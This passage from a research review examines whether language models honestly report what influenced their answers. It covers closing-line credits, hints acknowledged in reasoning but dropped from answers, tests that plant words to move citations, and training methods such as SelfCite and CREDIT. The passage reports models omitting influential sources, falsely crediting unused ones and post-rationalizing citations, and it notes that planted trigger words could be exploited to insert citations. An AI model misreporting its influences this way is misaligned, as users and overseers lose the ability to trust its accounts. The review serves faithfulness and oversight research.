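Qwen3-8B never credited an influential suggestion from an unsure user, but it nearly always credited the same answer when it appeared as a search result. It also credited about half of the search results it did not need. The model would therefore appear to cite too little in a study that tested only suggestions, and too much in one that tested only search results.

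The figures for passages are less certain than the others. They come from different questions, and Zhou and colleagues used one rerun instead of four to label influence.

Results differed for other open models. Qwen3-14B credited 81% of influential user suggestions and 21% of non-influential ones. For metadata tags, the figures were 100% and 72%. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 omitted most influential sources of every kind except search results.

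Agreement also depends on how the source is worded or formatted. Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy for metadata rose from 0.51 to 0.74 when the metadata tag was rephrased, and its balanced accuracy for tool output fell from 0.72 to 0.61 when the format was changed. Part of the increase for metadata may come from the scoring, because the judge rejected lines that merely copied the original tag.

Eight of the commercial models also received the answer in a system prompt, either as an answer key marked "for grading only" or as neutral context. The results for two of them show how much this matters:

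| Source | Gemini 3.1 Pro, influential / non-influential | GPT-5, influential / non-influential |
|---|---|---|
| User's suggestion | 8% / 1% | 16% / 3% |
| Answer key in the system prompt | 92% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Neutral note in the system prompt | 100% / 96% | 81% / 41% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never credited the user. It reported the answer key's influence nearly perfectly (balanced accuracy 0.96), but credited the neutral note whether or not it mattered (0.52). GPT-5 credited the answer key in none of the eight cases where it was influential, but with so few cases its true rate could be as high as 37%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had only six such cases.

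The standard instruction mentions information from the user, documents or passages, which a model might interpret as excluding the system prompt. Adding the system prompt to the list raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy for these notes only from 0.62 to 0.68 on the 105 questions, and from 0.59 to 0.63 on a set of 500. Leaving it out therefore explains little of the problem, at least for this model.

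When two sources gave conflicting answers, the three main open models scored 0.61 to 0.67 before any training, mainly because their self-reports left out the source whose answer they had not given. Among sources whose answers they did give, balanced accuracy was 0.48 to 0.56, close to chance.

### Changing the instruction

The standard instruction may cause some false attributions because it is ambiguous about sources that agree with what the model already knows. Zhou and colleagues tested the stricter instruction on open models, along with a milder one that keeps the standard wording and adds only that the model should name information if its answer would change without it. The table shows how often two untrained models credited influential and non-influential suggestions on the 105 questions.

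| Instruction | Qwen3-8B | Balanced accuracy | Qwen3-14B | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% / 1% | 0.49 | 81% / 21% | 0.80 |
| With the criterion added | 4% / 3% | 0.51 | 59% / 16% | 0.72 |
| Stricter | 22% / 9% | 0.56 | 97% / 46% | 0.76 |

Both new versions state the same test, but they had opposite effects on Qwen3-14B. Adding the criterion made it credit fewer suggestions, both influential and non-influential. The stricter version, which gives more reasons to write "none", made it credit more of both, including more than twice as many non-influential ones.

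On the larger set of 1,708 questions, the stricter wording again did not help much. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.53 to 0.57 for Qwen3-8B, fell from 0.69 to 0.67 for Qwen3-14B, and barely changed for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Training on removal results improved these models far more than either instruction did. Nobody tested the stricter wording on the commercial models, so the original wording may still explain some of GPT-5.5's false attributions.

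Asking a model whether it knows the answer to a question may reveal a suggestion's influence slightly better than reading its closing line. Zhou and colleagues asked the untrained models this, and took a low probability of "yes" as a sign that a suggestion had been influential. On agreeing answers from the larger set, this method reached a balanced accuracy of 0.63 for both Qwen models, compared with 0.52 and 0.61 for their closing lines. The comparison favors the new method because the researchers chose the best cut-off after seeing the results. It is also inexact because they scored the new method on answers from trained copies of the models.

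### Hints that appear in the reasoning but not in the answer

Other researchers plant a misleading hint in a multiple-choice question and check whether the model mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights on 498 exam and science questions. The six types of hint included a professor's opinion, a claim that the model had already chosen an option, and a supposedly leaked answer. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it in their reasoning at rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

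*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) uses the same data to compare the reasoning with the answer a user would see. It covers 10,506 cases in which the model chose the wrong option that the hint pointed to.

| Where the hint appears | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A reader who sees only the answers would find a trace of the hint in about a third of cases. The share of cases with a trace in the reasoning but not in the answer ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, though truncated outputs may have raised the second figure. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained a trace of the hint, although 93% of its reasoning texts did.

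The type of hint mattered here too. When models followed a professor's opinion, they mentioned it in both places in 58.8% of cases and in the reasoning alone in 38.7%. When they followed a claim about their earlier answer, they mentioned it only in the reasoning in 72.2% of cases. The claim of authority may explain the difference, since Qwen3-8B usually credited a user who claimed to be a professor, even though its closing lines left out other users' suggestions almost entirely.

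These results support the finding that models often leave influential information out of their answers, but the percentages measure only how often the texts contain certain keywords. Young searched for words such as "professor" or "expert" for the professor's opinion and "source" or "tagged" for a hint in the metadata. This kind of search can match a text that doesn't admit any influence and miss one that admits it in other words. Reasoning texts typically run to thousands of tokens, so a common word has many chances to appear.

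In a keyword search, 97.5% of reasoning texts mentioned the professor when the model followed the hint. In *Lie to Me*, a language model judged that 53.9% acknowledged the hint's influence. The two sets of cases differ slightly, but far too little to explain the gap. Most of it must come from the difference between mentioning a professor and saying that the professor's opinion affected the answer. The rate also depends on the method of judging. Three automated methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and for the professor's opinion, two of the methods agreed hardly more often than expected by chance.

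The keyword analysis also has a looser test of influence. It counts a hint as influential if the model chose the hinted wrong option, without checking whether the model would have chosen it anyway. Suppose a model gets 30% of questions wrong without a hint and spreads its errors evenly over the three wrong options. It would then choose the hinted option 10% of the time without the hint. The 10,506 cases make up about 30% of all responses, so under these invented assumptions up to a third of them might not have depended on the hint, and not mentioning the hint in those cases would not be an omission.

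Neither analysis reports how often models mentioned hints that had no effect, so neither gives a false-attribution rate or balanced accuracy. A model that mentioned every hint would get a perfect score for openness. The same problem appears in GPT-5 mini's closing lines, which have a low omission rate because the model tends to credit almost everything.

### Asking a model which parts of the input mattered

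A self-report can also rank the parts of an input by importance or describe a change that would reverse the decision. Early tests on smaller models gave mixed results. Madsen and colleagues (2024) found that the accuracy of such explanations depended strongly on the model and the dataset, according to a summary in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024).

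Randl and colleagues had three models with two to eight billion parameters classify food recall notices and film reviews, then name the most important phrases. They masked words in order of stated importance and checked whether the classification changed. The models' phrases did about as well in this test as phrases chosen by humans. The researchers suggest that models name the phrases a person would consider important, which are often also the ones that affect the classification. If that also holds for citations, a model would cite the passage that looks most relevant to a human reader, even when it would have given the same answer without it.

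The researchers also asked each model to rewrite the text with as few changes as possible so that its decision would flip. For film reviews, rewrites by the two larger models flipped the decision about 95% of the time, compared with 39% for the smallest model. For food recalls, success rates ranged from 11% to 41%. One model changed "salmonella" to "E. coli", which left the decision unchanged because both belong to the same category of hazard.

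*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with newer models. Entity resolution means deciding whether two records describe the same thing, for example whether two listings are for the same camera model. Three language models made this decision on ten datasets and scored the importance of each field in the records, such as the name or the sensor.

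The researchers then removed growing shares of the fields, starting with those the model had scored highest, and measured how well the model still matched records. They plotted performance against the share removed and took the area under the curve. A small area means performance fell quickly, as it should if the top-scoring fields mattered. The table compares the models' own scores with scores from two methods that alter the input and check how the decision changes. Lemon fits a linear surrogate model, and CERTA copies in values from other records until the decision flips.

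| Scores from | ChatGPT-5 | Llama 3.1-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, without worked examples | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| The model, with ten worked examples | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Lemon | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| CERTA | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The models' own scores were clearly worse at identifying the fields that mattered. Worked examples narrowed the gap but did not close it. Lemon and CERTA have an advantage because both already test the effect of changing the input. The study doesn't compare the models' scores with a random ranking of the fields, so it shows that better rankings exist, but not how much information the self-reports contain.

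The scores also depended on the prompt. Teofili and colleagues compared rankings of the same fields under different prompts and found an average correlation of 0.61 to 0.66 for ChatGPT-5 and 0.31 to 0.37 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. If two rankings conflict, at least one must be wrong about which fields mattered more, unless the prompt also changed how the model made its decision.

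As in the earlier study, the models did better when they had to propose a change that would flip the decision. Claude's proposed changes to whole fields flipped it in 79% to 83% of cases, depending on the prompt. The published whole-field results for ChatGPT-5 and Llama are identical on all ten datasets, which looks like a copying error, so they are not usable. The single-word results do differ, and success rates there averaged 62% to 78% across the three models. This test doesn't penalise large edits, so a model can flip the decision by rewriting most of a record, even if it can't identify the decisive part.

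Teofili and colleagues also checked whether each model's importance scores matched the changes it proposed. They write that agreement was best for Claude, but their figures show higher agreement for ChatGPT-5. The fields ChatGPT-5 proposed changing held 72% to 78% of its total importance score, compared with 28% to 43% for Claude. Either way, the scores and the proposed changes are both self-reports, so high agreement would show consistency rather than accuracy.

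These results cannot be converted into omission and false-attribution rates, because the models scored every field and never had to decide whether to credit it. They also could not choose "none", which is the correct report when an answer comes from memory. Matching two records requires reading them, so a model can rely on memory instead of the input less often than it can for a trivia question.

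### A single case with retrieved documents

The one example that Faizan and Alharthi describe concerns the question whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, received ten documents, correctly answered that both were American, and cited the two documents that HotpotQA lists as evidence. By the usual check against the answer key, the citations were perfect. Removing the documents one at a time gave a different picture:

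| | Influential | Non-influential |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | 1 | 1 |
| Not cited | 7 | 1 |

The omission rate is 88%, the false-attribution rate is 50% and balanced accuracy is 0.31, well below chance, but much of this is due to the settings. The system allowed at most two citations per answer, so with eight influential documents the model had to omit at least six.

The influence scores are also suspect. They averaged 0.97 over the ten documents on a scale from 0 to 1, so even the lowest score must have been at least 0.65. Removing the cited document that Faizan and Alharthi label non-influential therefore changed the output a great deal. The document scored below the threshold only because the threshold depended on the other scores, which were nearly all at the maximum.

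Removing almost any document, relevant or not, seems to have made this model rewrite its answer or change its citations. Faizan and Alharthi suggest that passages about other American filmmakers reinforced the nationality in the model's output. A simpler possibility is that the wording was unstable. Comparing only the final "yes" or "no" before and after each removal would show which documents the verdict depended on.

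## Testing citations by planting text in other passages

A tester can also check a citation by copying a few words of the answer into a passage that the model did not cite, then running the model again to see whether the citation moves to that passage. If it does, the model seems to have cited the passage because it contains the copied words, so the original citation may not show where the answer came from. Researchers use this test to estimate how often models post-rationalize, citing passages they did not use.

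### How the test works

The test has five steps:

1. Give the model a question with several numbered passages, and collect an answer with citations.
2. Pick a cited sentence and copy a few consecutive words from it.
3. Append the words to a passage that the model did not cite for that sentence. Leave the rest of the prompt, including the cited passage, as it was.
4. Run the model again with the same instructions.
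5. Find the matching sentence in the new answer and check whether it cites the doctored passage.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article about Ledger. Passage 4 was a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. The researchers appended four words of the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to passage 4. The model then gave the same answer but cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still in the prompt and supported the claim.

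### What the figure of 57% measures

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues introduced the test in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), the preprint of their 2025 paper. They reasoned that if a citation is faithful, adding an irrelevant document should not affect it as long as the answer stays the same. They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. The 1,444 questions came from Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia, and each prompt contained five passages.

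Command R+ marks the exact words that each citation covers, typically a name or short phrase of about four tokens. The researchers copied these words into a random document retrieved for another question, a document the model had judged relevant but not cited, or a document it had cited for a different statement. In 30% to 37% of tests, the words did not reappear in the new answer, so the researchers dropped these tests because they no longer had the same statement to compare.

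| Document that received the words | All tests | Words reappeared | Model cited the document | Share of tests where words reappeared | Share of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% | 9% |
| Relevant but uncited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% | 39% |
| Cited for another statement | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% | 35% |

The often repeated figure of 57% comes from the second row. The researchers added words from the answer to a relevant document that Command R+ had previously left uncited. In 57% of the tests in which those words reappeared, the model then cited that document. The abstract describes this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, which is easy to misread as a share of the model's ordinary citations. The conclusion of the published version more accurately gives 57% as a share of the insertions.

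Planting text in another passage also did not necessarily make the model drop its original citations. Command R+ can cite several documents for one statement, and on average it cited three. In one example, it named Carl Weathers as the actor who played Apollo Creed and cited documents 1 and 2. After the researchers added his name to document 5, a text about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, the model still cited documents 1 and 2 but also wrongly cited document 5.

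In the published version, Wallat and colleagues also checked whether the doctored documents lacked the claim. They took the cases in which the model had cited a doctored document and reran the question with fewer documents. In the 273 cases behind the 57%, the model produced the statement 57 times (21%) when given only the doctored document, and 111 times (41%) when given all the documents it had originally cited. The gap suggests that most doctored documents did not contain the claim. But the check is noisy, because the model failed to reproduce the statement more often than not even with all the originally cited documents.

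### Comparing with a run without planted words

Some citations of a doctored passage might have appeared without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore added a control, which uses the same prompt without those words, and subtracted its result:

attributable rate = share citing the passage with the words − share citing it without them

They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct about 500 questions from each of four datasets. NQ, QAMPARI and HAGRID draw on Wikipedia, and RAGTruth draws on web pages. Each prompt contained five passages and told the model to answer only from them, with exactly one citation per sentence. Because the model could not add a second citation to a sentence, it could only change which passage it cited.

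Qwen2.5 doesn't mark the words that a citation covers, so the researchers planted the sentence's longest run of four consecutive words, measured by total characters. They then matched the original sentence to the one in the new answer with the greatest word overlap. They counted every test, whether or not the planted words reappeared. The same four words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers even when nothing was planted, so their reappearance doesn't show that the planting had an effect.

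The three variants of the test need different controls:

- **A retrieved passage that the answer did not cite.** This is the main variant. Deleting the planted words restores the original prompt exactly, and with greedy decoding the model repeats its original answer, which did not cite the passage. The control rate is therefore zero by design.
- **A passage from another question.** The researchers replaced an uncited passage with a foreign one and planted the words there. Because the foreign passage might attract citations by itself, they had to measure the control. Across all models and question sets, the control runs cited the foreign passage in 17 of 7,625 cases, or 0.2%.
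- **A passage that the answer cited for a different sentence.** If any citation of this passage counts, wherever it appears in the answer, the control rate is 100%, because the researchers had selected passages that the answer already cited.

The table shows the attributable rates in percentage points. The last two columns both cover the third variant, with different ways of counting.

| Question set | Uncited passage | Foreign passage | Cited elsewhere, any citation counts | Cited elsewhere, only the same claim counts |
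|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0 | 10.8 | −15.9 | 13.0 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 4.4 | −21.1 | 13.0 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 7.6 | −18.0 | 19.7 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 2.1 | −10.4 | 10.6 |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the main result as roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia-based questions. That fits NQ and HAGRID, but the rate is one in eleven for QAMPARI and about one in eight for the three sets together (145 of 1,123). The rate on RAGTruth was much lower, with a 95% interval of 1.8% to 3.9%, and this was true of every model they tested. RAGTruth has longer answers and takes its passages from the web, and the researchers can't tell which of these differences matters. A rate from one set of questions is therefore a poor guide to a model's behaviour on another.

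In the third variant, the model cited the doctored passage in 79% to 90% of runs, but the control rate was 100%. Subtracting 100% can never leave a positive difference, so this way of counting could not have detected post-rationalization even if it was common. The negative differences only show that planting words sometimes changed the answer enough for the model to stop citing the passage altogether. When the researchers counted only citations for the sentence they had copied from, the control rate fell to 1 in 876, and between 11% and 20% of citations moved. Only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

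These rates apply only to the answers left after two filters. On NQ, the model declined to answer 149 of 499 questions. Of its 350 answers, 35 broke the rule of one citation per sentence, and the researchers discarded those 35 entirely.

### Whether the control undermines the 57%

The 57% is a raw rate, since Wallat and colleagues did not subtract a control, but it comes from relevant documents that Command R+ had not cited, as in Khan and Bhuyan's main variant. Deleting the planted words would restore the original prompt, so if the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the control rate is zero and the 57% needs no correction. If the model chose its words with some randomness, it would have cited some of these documents on a second run even without the planted words, and only a control run could show how many.

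Khan and Bhuyan's criticism shows why a control is necessary, but it probably doesn't lower either figure by much. The 55% for documents cited elsewhere seems more open to the criticism, because that test resembles the variant with a 100% control. But Wallat and colleagues checked whether the model cited the document for the particular statement they had copied, and Khan and Bhuyan's control was also close to zero under that kind of scoring.

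Both figures come from NQ, so the dataset does not explain the difference between 57% and 14.0%. Part of the difference comes from a filter that leaves out tests in which the words did not reappear. Without it, the 57% becomes 39%. The citation rules probably matter too, since Command R+ could add a relevant document to the three it typically cited, while Qwen2.5-7B had to give up its original citation. For foreign documents, the two studies' results are close, at 12% (9% without the filter) and 10.8%. The models, the search methods and the choice of words to plant also differed, so the gap is not evidence that Command R+ cites less faithfully than Qwen2.5-7B.

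### Search agents that learned from correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also asked whether training a model to find correct answers makes its citations more faithful. They tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, whose developers trained each one from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning. In this method, the model attempts many questions, software scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Search-R1's score is based on whether the answer exactly matches a reference answer, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025).

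All four models received the same passages and could not search for others. The table shows how often their citations moved to an uncited passage.

| Question set | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

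Search-R1 and ReSearch did not differ significantly from the original model on any set. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 percentage points, so a large improvement is unlikely. But on NQ, 7 points is half the original model's rate of moved citations, and the 95% interval for Search-R1 runs from 6.9 points lower to 4.2 points higher. Training could therefore have prevented a third of the moved citations on NQ without the study detecting it.

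R-Search had a higher rate than the original model on all four sets, but the difference was significant only on RAGTruth, at 3.0 points (95% interval 1.2 to 4.8). That difference was smaller and no longer significant when the researchers used foreign passages or counted citations anywhere in the answer, so the evidence that R-Search got worse is modest.

*R-Search* (2025) is also the only one of the three to reward more than correct answers and format, because it adds a reward for evidence. The agent writes out the evidence it has collected, a second model answers the question from that evidence alone, and the reward depends on how good this answer is. The agent learns to collect useful evidence, but it is not rewarded for matching each sentence to the passage it came from. None of the three rewards would penalise citing the cartoon passage for Heath Ledger.

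The comparison has some limitations. The agents had learned to search in several rounds and to write in their own format, and the test allowed neither. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of NQ questions and 52% of QAMPARI questions, compared with 30% and 37% for the original model, so the models' rates come from somewhat different questions. Search-R1 was also trained on NQ questions. Because no model was trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, the study can't separate the effect of the rewards from the effect of the data.

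### What a moved citation shows

Once the planted words are in a passage, citing it is not clearly wrong. Khan and Bhuyan told the model to answer only from the passages, and the doctored passage contained part of the answer. They acknowledge that a model that cites it may simply be following instructions, but they did not check the flagged cases by hand to see how often that was the case.

In the Heath Ledger example, the cartoon passage (passage 4) already mentioned Batman and the Joker, so it shared more with the claim than the planted words, contrary to Khan and Bhuyan's description of doctored passages. With "Heath Ledger plays the" added at the end, it contained the actor, the character and the hero's name. It still didn't mention the film, and passage 1 was clearly the better source, but a hurried human reader might also accept passage 4 as support. The same problem could explain part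 of the difference between relevant and random documents in the results for Command R+, because a few added words can make a relevant document appear to support the claim, but are unlikely to do so for a speech by Nixon.

The test shows something about how the model places citations, but it can't show where the answer came from. Suppose the model took Ledger's name from passage 1, then placed its citation by looking for a passage with matching words. In the original prompt, this method leads to passage 1, the true source. In the doctored prompt, it can lead to passage 4. If the model instead knew the name from training and used the same method, each prompt would produce the same citation as before.

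A citation that doesn't change when text is planted in another passage isn't necessarily faithful. A model could answer from memory, compare the meaning of its answer with each passage and reliably cite the best match. Planting four words elsewhere would not change its citations, but they would still be post-rationalized. The rates measured by planting text are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often a model post-rationalizes.

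The test does show that wording alone can determine a citation. Van Dort and Heuss similarly found that a model's decision to cite relies heavily on matching names, and they warn that someone could exploit such triggers to insert citations that promote particular statements. If planted text can easily change a model's citations, readers have less reason to treat any of them as evidence of where an answer came from, even though many will point to the right passage.

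Planting four unrelated words as a further control would show whether adding any text at all attracts citations. Khan and Bhuyan always put the planted words at the end, so varying their position would show whether it matters.

### Changing the fact in every passage

*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) provides more direct evidence of post-rationalization with an alteration test. It replaces a value from the answer, usually a date, with a false one in every passage that contains it. A model that still gives the original value must have drawn on its memory.

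On ASQA, a set of factual questions, 1.2% to 15.7% of claims came from memory, depending on the model. Models with at least three billion parameters attached a citation to 89% to 100% of these claims, about as often as to claims from the passages. Qwen2.5-7B cited a passage for all 35 of its claims from memory, although none of the cited passages still contained the value. Unlike the moved citations, these citations cannot be a sensible response to words in the passage.

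For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of claims that came from memory rose with the size of the error in the false date, from 4.6% when the date was 2 to 5 years off to 8.2% at 18 to 40 years and 16.3% at more than a century. An early version of the test changed the text of the passages but not their titles, which roughly doubled the measured rates. In about a quarter of cases, Qwen2.5-14B's output included the value in the passage, the value from memory and a comment that the source seemed wrong.

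Both tests used Qwen2.5-7B on QAMPARI. Planting text in other passages moved 9.1% of citations (29 of 319), but when a claim's value was changed in the passages, the model still gave the original value for only 2.4% of claims (3 of 124). If citations moved only when the model had answered from memory, the two rates should be similar. The difference suggests that some citations moved even though the model had taken the answer from the passages. This evidence is weak because the two tests used different prompts and kinds of claim, and the 2.4% rests on only three cases. Changing the value also fails to detect an answer from memory if the model switches to the passage's value when the two conflict.

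Abbas and colleagues used software to score how well the cited passage supported each claim by Qwen2.5-7B. The scores were no better than chance at identifying which claims came from the model's memory. An accurate check would have caught these claims, because the passages cited for them contained a different value. In an ordinary prompt, where the passage agrees with the model's memory, even a perfect check would not reveal that a claim came from memory.

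### Why these rates are not comparable

It is tempting to compare the 14.0% from planting with the false-attribution rates from removal tests, but the rates count different things.

| Rate | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Planting, Khan and Bhuyan | Claims whose citation moves to the doctored passage | All cited claims in the test |
| Planting, Wallat and colleagues | Statements for which the model cites the doctored document | Statements whose words reappear in the new answer |
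| Changed value, Abbas and colleagues | Claims that keep the original value | Claims that clearly give either the original or the false value |
| Removal, Zhou and colleagues | Non-influential sources that the model credits | All non-influential sources |

The first three are calculated over what the model wrote, whereas the false-attribution rate is calculated over sources, including those the model never credited. In the earlier example with 100 sources, the false-attribution rate was 40 out of 80, or 50%, but 40 of the model's 56 credits, or 71%, were false. If each credit were a citation and a planting test moved 8 of them, the test's rate would be 8 out of 56, or 14%. Those 8 need not be among the 40 false credits, because a citation of an influential passage can move too.

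No formula converts one rate into another. Adding irrelevant passages that the model ignores lowers the false-attribution rate, because each one counts as a non-influential source that the model correctly left uncited. The planting rate doesn't count these passages, although they may still change the model's behaviour. If a model cites every passage for every sentence, its false-attribution rate is 100%, but the planting test can't produce a rate because there is no uncited passage in which to plant the words.

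## Training models to report what removal would show

A developer can run removal tests on many answers and then train the model to write citations or closing lines that match the results. When a user asks a question, the trained model predicts in a single run what a removal test would show. The methods below differ in whether they train citations, closing lines, explanations or reasoning.

### Rewarding citations that matter

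Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, trained a model that answers questions about long documents and cites numbered sentences after each statement. They score a citation by the probability of the statement r under different prompts. Let C be all the sentences in the prompt and E the cited ones:

necessity = log P(r | C) − log P(r | C without E)

sufficiency = log P(r | E) − log P(r | C)

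Necessity is the leave-one-out score, applied to all the cited sentences at once. Sufficiency is zero if the cited sentences alone make the statement as likely as the full prompt does, and negative if something is missing. Adding the two cancels the probability under the full prompt:

reward = log P(r | E) − log P(r | C without E)

The table applies this to the invented bridge examples, assuming that irrelevant text has no effect on the probabilities.

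| Citation | Necessity | Sufficiency | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure bridge, its only passage | 2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |
| Obscure bridge, one of two duplicates | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obscure bridge, both duplicates | 2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |
| Obscure bridge, one of two jointly needed passages | 2.20 | −2.20 | 0 |
| Obscure bridge, both jointly needed passages | 2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |
| Famous bridge, its only passage | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |

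If the reward measured only necessity, the model could earn full reward by citing just one of the two passages that the answer needs together. The sufficiency term prevents this. When two passages are duplicates, the model gets the reward only if it cites both copies.

For the famous bridge, citing the passage scores close to zero, which is still higher than the −0.02 for citing nothing. The reward therefore helps a model choose between passages but does little to stop it from citing one it didn't need.

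The simplest way to use the reward is best-of-N selection. The model writes its answer, and at each citation the software samples ten candidate lists of sentences, scores them and keeps the best. The statements stay the same. Many candidates are duplicates, which leaves about five distinct lists per statement.

To avoid this extra work for every answer, Chuang and colleagues also trained the model on pairs of responses to 2,000 questions. Both responses in a pair make the same statements, but one has the original citations and the other has the selected ones. Training makes the selected version more likely relative to the original.

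The selected citations were slightly longer, so the model could learn to cite more instead of citing better. To prevent this, the researchers added random nearby sentences to the original citations until both versions cited the same amount. On HotpotQA, this training raised the citation score from 64.1 to 71.5. Training without the added sentences lowered the score to 60.5.

The main test was LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of five datasets. GPT-4o judges how fully the cited text supports each statement and whether each cited passage is relevant. The benchmark combines these two judgments into an F1 score out of 100.

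| System | Citation F1 |
|---|---|
| LongCite-8B, the starting model | 73.8 |
| With best-of-N selection | 77.5 |
| With preference training | 77.9 |
| With both | 79.1 |
| Citations from ContextCite, 32 ablations | 64.3 |
| Citations from ContextCite, 256 ablations | 68.9 |

The comparison with ContextCite is uneven because LongCite-8B had already been trained to cite on 45,000 examples, while the ContextCite citations came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had no citation training. LongCite-8B beat ContextCite even without SelfCite.

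In a second, fairer experiment, Chuang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 11,000 answers with citations taken from ContextCite, and the model scored 65.7. Preference training raised the score to 69.9, and adding best-of-N selection raised it to 71.5. These scores put SelfCite 1.0 points above 256 ablations without best-of-N selection and 2.6 points above with it.

These scores measure whether the cited text supports the answer, so the gains show that removal scores help to find supporting text. The gains don't show that the trained model cites only what its answers depend on.

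### Training the closing line

CREDIT, the method Zhou and colleagues introduced in October 2026, trains the model to write "none" when an answer doesn't depend on a source. It has four steps:

1. **Generate.** The model answers questions with a source in the prompt and ends each answer with a "RELIED ON" line.
2. **Measure.** Four reruns without the source determine whether it was influential. Unscored cases drop out.
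3. **Relabel.** Software replaces only the closing line. If the source was influential, the new line names it and adds "I would not have given this answer without it". Otherwise it reads "RELIED ON: none".
4. **Fine-tune.** The model trains on its own reasoning and answers with the corrected lines, using at most two non-influential examples for each influential one.

Each model's labels come from its own reruns, because a suggestion that changes one model's answer may not change another's. Training covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI system. The table shows the results for user suggestions on 105 trivia questions.

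| Model | Balanced accuracy | Omission rate | False-attribution rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 → 0.86 | 100% → 14% | 1% → 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 → 0.90 | 19% → 6% | 21% → 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.60 → 0.87 | 66% → 7% | 14% → 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 0.62 → 0.85 | 56% → 19% | 19% → 12% |

Two further training runs of Qwen3-8B reached 0.87 and 0.90. The false-attribution rate rose for two models, but omissions fell by much more. On the 1,708 questions used for the commercial models, the four trained models scored between 0.79 and 0.81, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.5, the best commercial model. The commercial models received only the instruction, not the training.

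Even after training, the share of credits that are correct depends on how often suggestions are influential. On those 1,708 questions, trained Qwen3-8B credited 68% of influential suggestions and 10% of non-influential ones. A little over 70% of its credits were correct because its answers often depended on suggestions. If a model had the same error rates but depended on suggestions as rarely as Claude Opus 5.5, only about one credit in five would be correct.

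The improvement comes from the removal results, not just from practice in writing closing lines. When Zhou and colleagues gave each training example the closing line of another example chosen at random, balanced accuracy stayed at 0.50. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that training on explanations constructed to fit the model's own predictions made its explanations more faithful in most settings, whereas training on correct task answers often improved faithfulness by less than 0.01 or reduced it.

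The method may need fewer than four reruns per question. With labels from a single rerun, Qwen3-8B still reached 0.83, and the difference from 0.86 is within the margin of error.

### Acknowledgment in the reasoning does not reach the answer

Verbalization fine-tuning (VFT), which Turpin and colleagues proposed in 2025, trains a model to acknowledge in its reasoning what influenced it, so that a monitor can read it there. Zhou and colleagues built a version for Qwen3-8B from the same responses as CREDIT. When a suggestion influenced the answer, they added a sentence to the reasoning: "The user suggested X, and that suggestion is shaping my answer here".

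The trained model's reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.74, with 20% omissions and 32% false attributions, but its closing lines stayed at 0.50. The training examples could have been part of the reason, because they kept the model's original closing lines, which read "none" in 59% of the influential cases. The researchers therefore repeated the training without having the model learn from those lines. The resulting model, described earlier, acknowledged none of the influential suggestions in its closing lines, so the original lines do not explain the failure.

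A model can also learn accurate closing lines without any training on its reasoning. Qwen3-8B scored 0.88 when trained only on the text after the reasoning. Training on the closing line alone failed because the model then left out the final answer in 109 of 120 responses.

As a result, the reasoning and the closing line can disagree. After CREDIT training, Qwen3-8B often still drafted a closing line in its reasoning, and the final line contradicted the draft in 26% of those responses, up from 2% before training. In one example, the user asked how many houses there are in a game of Monopoly and suggested 32. The model credited its own knowledge of the game in the draft but credited the user in the final line. It had answered 32 in all four reruns without the suggestion, so the draft was right.

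### Does the report add anything to agreement?

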